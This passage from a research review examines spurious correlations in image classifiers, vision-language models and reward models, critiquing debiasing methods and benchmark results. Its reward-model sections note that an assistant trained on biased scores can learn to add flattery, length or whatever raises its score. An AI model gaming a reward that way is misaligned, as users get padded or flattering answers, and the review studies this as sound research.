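Each combination of a bias label i and a true class j forms a cell. The method first calculates a factor for each cell:

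> factor(i, j) = P(i) / P(i | j)

Multiplying every sample's weight by this factor would give all classes the same mix of bias labels, so the bias label would no longer predict the class. Zhao and Zhang then divide the factor by the number of samples in the cell to get each sample's weight. This division has a large effect in a calculation for Waterbirds with the true backgrounds.

| Group | Share of training set | Share after applying the factor alone | Share with the final weights |
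|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 56.9% | 3.7% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 17.2% | 70.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 6.0% | 1.3% |

With the factor alone, 74% of each kind of bird appears on land, which removes the correlation. With the final weights, 98% of the waterbirds the network trains on are on land and 87% of the landbirds are on water, so the correlation is reversed. Zhao and Zhang describe their weighting as more aggressive than ordinary group balancing, with the largest weight up to 1,000 times the smallest. For Waterbirds, the formula gives a ratio of about 1,200. They argue that equal weights are not enough because large groups contain more varied samples.

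The approach works well on the usual benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.2% on CelebA and 78.5% on CivilComments. The researchers chose the final model by its accuracy on the worst class, a criterion that needs no bias labels. On UrbanCars, accuracy dropped by 4.9 points when both the background and the second object were unusual, compared with 69.2 points for ordinary training.

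Their main experiments include no unbiased training data, on which the method could fail badly. Suppose an unbiased dataset has two classes of 500 images each, and the auxiliary network has learned the target well enough to classify 98% of each class correctly. The 20 images it misclassifies would form the two "conflicting" cells. By the formula, they would receive about 98% of the total weight, so the main model would train almost entirely on 20 images, some of them perhaps mislabelled. Kuang and colleagues describe a milder form of this failure. Selecting confident samples does not obviously prevent it, because in unbiased data those samples are simply clear examples of their class.

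Zhao and Zhang expect the auxiliary model to be less reliable on datasets such as CivilComments and CelebA, which has only one rare group. Its F1 score for finding the smallest group, which would be 1 if it found every member and included nothing else, was 0.47 on CelebA and 0.64 on Waterbirds. Yet worst-group accuracy on CelebA was practically the same with predicted bias labels as with true ones (89.2% and 89.1%). Some of the improvement on CelebA must therefore come from something other than identifying blond men correctly, possibly from giving more weight to blond people in general.

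### Finding the bias in clusters of samples

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network already trained in the ordinary way. Its method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), leaves the network's feature layers unchanged and works with the list of numbers they produce for each sample. It averages these lists within each class to get the class centre. NSF treats a sample as part of the minority if its list is closer to another class's centre than to its own.

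A simple model shows when this works. Each sample has a core feature y, which is +1 or −1 and equals its class, and a spurious feature a, which is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the class with probability ρ. The network represents the spurious feature at a scale of B, so a sample lies at (Ba, y), apart from noise. The centre of class y then lies at ((2ρ − 1)By, y). When a conflicts with y, the core feature pulls the sample toward the right centre and the spurious feature pulls it toward the wrong one. The spurious feature wins if

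> B² × (2ρ − 1) > 1

If it does, the method perfectly separates aligned from conflicting samples in this model. Otherwise, every sample lies closer to its own centre and the method finds no minority.

| Agreement between spurious feature and class (ρ) | Scale B needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | More than 1.05 |
| 75% | More than 1.41 |
| 60% | More than 2.24 |
| 50% (no correlation) | Impossible |

The method can therefore detect a weak correlation only if the network represents the spurious feature much more strongly than the core one. Li and colleagues say that weaker biases may limit the method.

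After the split, NSF averages the majority and the minority with equal weight to estimate where the class centre would be without the bias. It then learns to rescale each number in the list so that samples move toward these corrected centres, which shrinks the numbers that carry the spurious feature. Finally, it trains a new classifier, drawing equally from the two groups. This takes seconds because the large network doesn't change.

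Unlike the other methods, NSF has a safeguard that leaves a class out when learning the rescaling if that class has no minority. In theory this protects unbiased data, but almost every network puts some samples nearer to the wrong centre just because they are difficult or mislabelled, so the safeguard may seldom take effect.

Li and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% with ordinary training to 70.2%. But retraining the final layer on balanced classes reached 74.6% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which used the same preprocessing and groups. Much of the improvement on CheXpert may therefore come from correcting for unequal class sizes.

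### How weak or rare were the biases in these tests?

Of these repairs, DiD is the only one whose designers built datasets with weak, rare and absent biases to test it. Experiments with the other methods give some indirect evidence of how they handle such biases.

Zhao and Zhang varied the share of conflicting images in Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 0.5% to 5%. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images.

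| Dataset | Conflicting images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Zhao and Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 89.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 94.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 96.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 98.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 55.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 64.7% |
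| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.1% | 39.9% | 71.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 78.1% |

On Colored MNIST, the advantage of Learning from Failure shrinks from 17 points to nothing as the bias weakens, which agrees with the pattern Kuang and colleagues found. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the advantage grows from 5 to 11 points, so the pattern doesn't always hold over this range. The newer method stays far ahead of both throughout. But even at the weakest bias in the table, 95% of the images are aligned, compared with 50% under LMLP, and every image carries a biased feature.

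A small experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to a rare bias in real data. They swapped the roles of the two attributes in CelebA, making gender the target and hair colour the spurious attribute. About 15% of the people in the training set are blond, and about 6% of those are men, compared with roughly 42% of the whole set. By the KL formula, blond hair has a magnitude of about 0.5, while other hair colours have almost none. The prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is therefore about 15%, the same as for COMPAS.

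Ordinary training already reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group in this task. NSF raised that to 92.4% but lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%, which would be about 560 more errors on the standard test set. If the worst group is blond men, NSF classified about three more of them correctly.

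## Do large pretrained models still pick up such biases?

Most of the experiments so far trained an image network or BERT on one labelled dataset, so researchers could count how often each feature appeared with each label. Large vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images, learn from enormous collections of web images and text with no fixed set of labels. Nobody can list every feature in such data, so researchers look for spurious correlations in the models' mistakes instead. They have found many, but it is much less clear how common these correlations are.

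### Collecting correlations from a model's errors

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark of 124 spurious correlations called SpuriVerse. They worked in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious correlation could explain, and which feature was to blame. This left 1,717 questions. Human annotators accepted 194 of them, correcting the named feature where necessary.
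3. GPT-4o wrote two short scene descriptions for each question. Both had the same correct answer, but only one contained the spurious feature.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 pictures. The team kept a question if at least one model was 30 or more percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

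In one example, a picture shows someone holding an umbrella while the sun shines, and a model answers that the weather is rainy. Comparing this picture with a paired one without the umbrella tests whether the umbrella causes the error, since the correct answer is "sunny" for both.

Ten pictures per set is a small sample, though. If a model is right half the time whether or not the feature is present, chance alone would produce a large enough gap in 13% of cases. With three such models making independent errors, at least one would show the gap for about a third of the questions. Of the 194 questions, 64% passed, so chance can't explain most of them, but it may explain some.

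### How the models scored

The team tested 15 models, all released by mid-2025, and the table shows six of them. The "other questions" are a random sample from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original images | Generated pictures with the feature | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
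| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

On the original images, every model scored below random guessing. GPT-4o's low score results from the selection, because the set contains only questions it had already got wrong. The other models were not used in that first selection step, so their scores are better evidence that different models make the same mistakes.

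Yang, Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between the original images and the other questions to the spurious features. However, part of the gap must come from a difference in difficulty, because they selected one set for errors and drew the other at random. Comparing the generated images with and without the feature would be fairer, but they had already used that difference to select the questions.

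Some of the 124 cases also fit the definition of a spurious correlation only loosely. About a third involve objects that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. But in another case, a model mistakes a mannequin for a person, which could just be poor recognition. The team inferred the correlations from model errors and did not count how often they occur in any model's training data.

The 124 questions make up 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors, but this figure doesn't estimate how common such biases are, because the strict filters discarded many candidates and the method can't find cases where a shortcut led to the right answer. A different model in the first step could also have produced a different list. Yang, Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they relied on two annotators from their own team and on multiple-choice questions.

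### Can a model learn to avoid shortcuts in general?

Warning the models about spurious features helped somewhat. When GPT-4o was prompted to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Prompting it only to reason step by step raised accuracy to 25.0%.

Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) had a larger effect. The researchers trained two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others, using five random splits. Each test set had about 25 original images.

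| Training data | Llama: original images | Llama: other questions | Qwen: original images | Qwen: other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Other questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and other questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

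Both models improved greatly on correlations they had not seen in training, but training on the generated pictures lowered their accuracy on other questions by 14 to 17 points. It would therefore raise average accuracy only if spurious questions made up more than about 30% of the total for Llama, or about 25% for Qwen. Like the methods tested on Colored MNIST, this kind of debiasing does net harm when the bias is rare.

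Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts for part of their ordinary accuracy. Another possibility is that the models learned a new shortcut during fine-tuning. The tempting answer is wrong in every spurious training question, so a model could do well by avoiding it. Testing the fine-tuned models on matching pictures without the spurious feature would help distinguish these explanations.

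### Do larger models rely less on spurious features?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem. The study tested 194 publicly available models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, none of them trained on the test tasks. These models score how well an image matches a caption, so they can classify a portrait by comparing its scores for captions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair".

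The first two rows below show rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both measures. The last row shows the average change when only model size increased.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Effect of a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

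Larger models were better at ordinary recognition in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead the model, larger models did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. The average loss of 4.2 points is therefore uncertain, and some changes were much larger. In one series of three models, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as size increased.

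Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the size and quality of the training data matter more. The evidence for size is fairly consistent, but the evidence for quality is mixed. They attribute a 25-point gap on UrbanCars between models trained on two datasets of similar size to curation alone, although the models also differed in design. In their results, models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection, and on its unfiltered counterpart had the same average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (62.0%), but those trained on the filtered collection did far better on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%).

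The best model for CelebA reached 89.2% accuracy on the worst group, about as high as Group DRO in Liu and colleagues' experiments and far above their ordinary network (47.2%). The pretrained models were never trained on CelebA's skewed labels, so training on those labels may cause much of the failure on this benchmark. But 89.2% is the best of 194 results, and the average for many pretraining datasets was below 80%.

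### Surface features in preference data

Developers of chat assistants also train models on human judgements. They show people two responses to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict these choices. It gives each response a score r, and the difference in scores determines the predicted preference:

> P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Developers then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. If people tend to prefer longer responses because they contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

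In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write pairs of responses to 100 questions, with each pair meant to differ only in that feature. Three people chose the better response in each pair by majority vote. The team compared these choices with those of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public dataset.

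The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. They preferred the longer response 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the response with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often. Across the five features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

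Both correlations come from the rewritten pairs, so they don't measure how well the features predict preferences in the training data. To measure that, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training examples. When only one response used a list, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time.

The team argues that reward models amplify small imbalances like these, but the jargon figures fit a different explanation better. The models chose jargon slightly less often than the annotators in the training data had, while the people in the new experiment chose it far less often than either. Jargon in ordinary responses may accompany real expertise, whereas GPT-4o had added it for no reason. The models apparently failed to distinguish the two cases, so they relied on a spurious correlation without amplifying it.

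The human judgements are also noisy. Three people choosing at random between two responses would score 75% on the team's measure of agreement. The annotators scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, though the option to answer "tie" probably lowered these figures. Some of the disagreement between models and people on individual pairs must therefore be noise. The overall rates, such as 60.1% against 33.7%, are more reliable.

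To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added it to the rejected response, and trained the models further on the modified pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
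| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The repair clearly brought the models closer to people only for vagueness and jargon. The models had been no more biased than people toward lists and flattery, so reducing their bias toward these features could only move them further from people. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The method depends on knowing which features to correct, much as Group DRO depends on bias labels.

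### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models have similar problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) reported that five high-quality reward models, including the best available at the time, were still biased with respect to length, flattery and overconfidence. It also reported biases related to answer order and toward the styles of particular language models.

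Other researchers have looked for biases that nobody had listed in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them repeatedly. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spaces or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six candidate biases from only 50 pairs of responses, including a preference for prestigious language. Training on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

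Reward models may get such biases from the language models they are built on, as well as from preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models and found that their values differed systematically by base model. The differences remained when the team trained its own reward models on the same preference data. Counting features in that data would therefore miss some of what a reward model has learned.

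### Planting correlations during post-training

Controlled experiments can show more directly how a known correlation affects a language model. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a planted pattern. They used three training methods:

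- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make the preferred response in each pair more likely than the rejected one.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from responses marked as good or bad.

Some of the patterns were irrelevant details, such as a date that appeared in every correct answer and no incorrect one. Others restricted the correct answers, for example to numbers from 1 to 5. The table shows the three models' average accuracy when 10% and when 90% of the examples were affected.

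| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain words in correct answers | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: all correct answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: certain words in correct answers | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions on a text: a date in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
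| Questions on a text: answers always late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a text: "no answer" always correct | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Writing with a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On the two remaining datasets, which also tested whether models follow writing instructions, most scores were close to zero.

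The irrelevant words and dates did almost no measurable damage, even when they appeared in 90% of the examples. The models may still have learned them, because the test measured only correctness, and a model could add a date to every answer and still answer correctly. The largest loss came from training a model to reply "no answer" to almost everything, which is closer to teaching it a wrong answer than to planting a misleading clue.

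Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths and that SFT is better for questions about a text. But DPO's scores at the 10% level were nearly identical on all four text datasets, between 30.5% and 31.1%, which may mean that DPO changed the models very little. Comparing them with the models before training, or with a version trained on clean data, would help to show whether it did.

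The difference between 10% and 90% is more like a difference in prevalence than in magnitude, because the word or date always indicates the right answer within the affected pairs. For all such words and dates, accuracy changed by less than 3 points between the two levels. Unlike the image experiments, these results therefore don't suggest that common biases do more harm than rare ones, but the test could easily miss the harm.

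### Magnitude and prevalence in free text

Kuang and colleagues' two measures can be adapted to preference data because each pair of responses has a simple label, the response people preferred. A feature would be a difference between the responses, such as "only the first one uses a list". Pairs in which both responses or neither use a list would be bias-neutral if people prefer the first response 50% of the time.

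Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference of 65.5% for lists and 54.4% for jargon in the training data. If the order of the responses is random, each position wins half the time overall, so these preferences have magnitudes of 0.05 and 0.004. Both are below the threshold of 0.1, so neither feature would contribute to the prevalence.

That threshold may be too high for reward models. In an ordinary classifier, a weak bias affects only the inputs that contain the feature. But an assistant trained on a reward model's scores can learn to include whatever raises the score, so even a rare feature could become common. The bias would then matter much more often than the feature's prevalence in the preference data suggests.

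Open-ended output without such pairs has no agreed set of labels whose distribution a feature could shift. Researchers could measure how features of the question affect one property of the output, such as whether a response recommends seeing a doctor, but they would have to repeat this for every property of interest. Calculating the magnitudes for pretraining would also require access to the training data.

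Researchers have made more progress on the separate problem of finding the features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a text's internal representation into a few active features, to find differences between responses without a preset list. In seven preference datasets, a few human-readable features accounted for most of the preference signal the method could predict. Whether people liked a feature depended on the setting. Reddit users preferred jokes and informal language, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them.

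Movva and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. This is close to the distinction between how often a feature varies and how strongly it predicts the label. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) instead gives each trait a single strength. For wordier responses, this was 0.34, 0.16 and 0.26 in three datasets. For vision-language models, *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a method for finding and naming unexpected associations without first choosing a classification task. None of these works calculates bias magnitude and prevalence as Kuang and colleagues define them, and there appears to be no published measurement of the two for free text.
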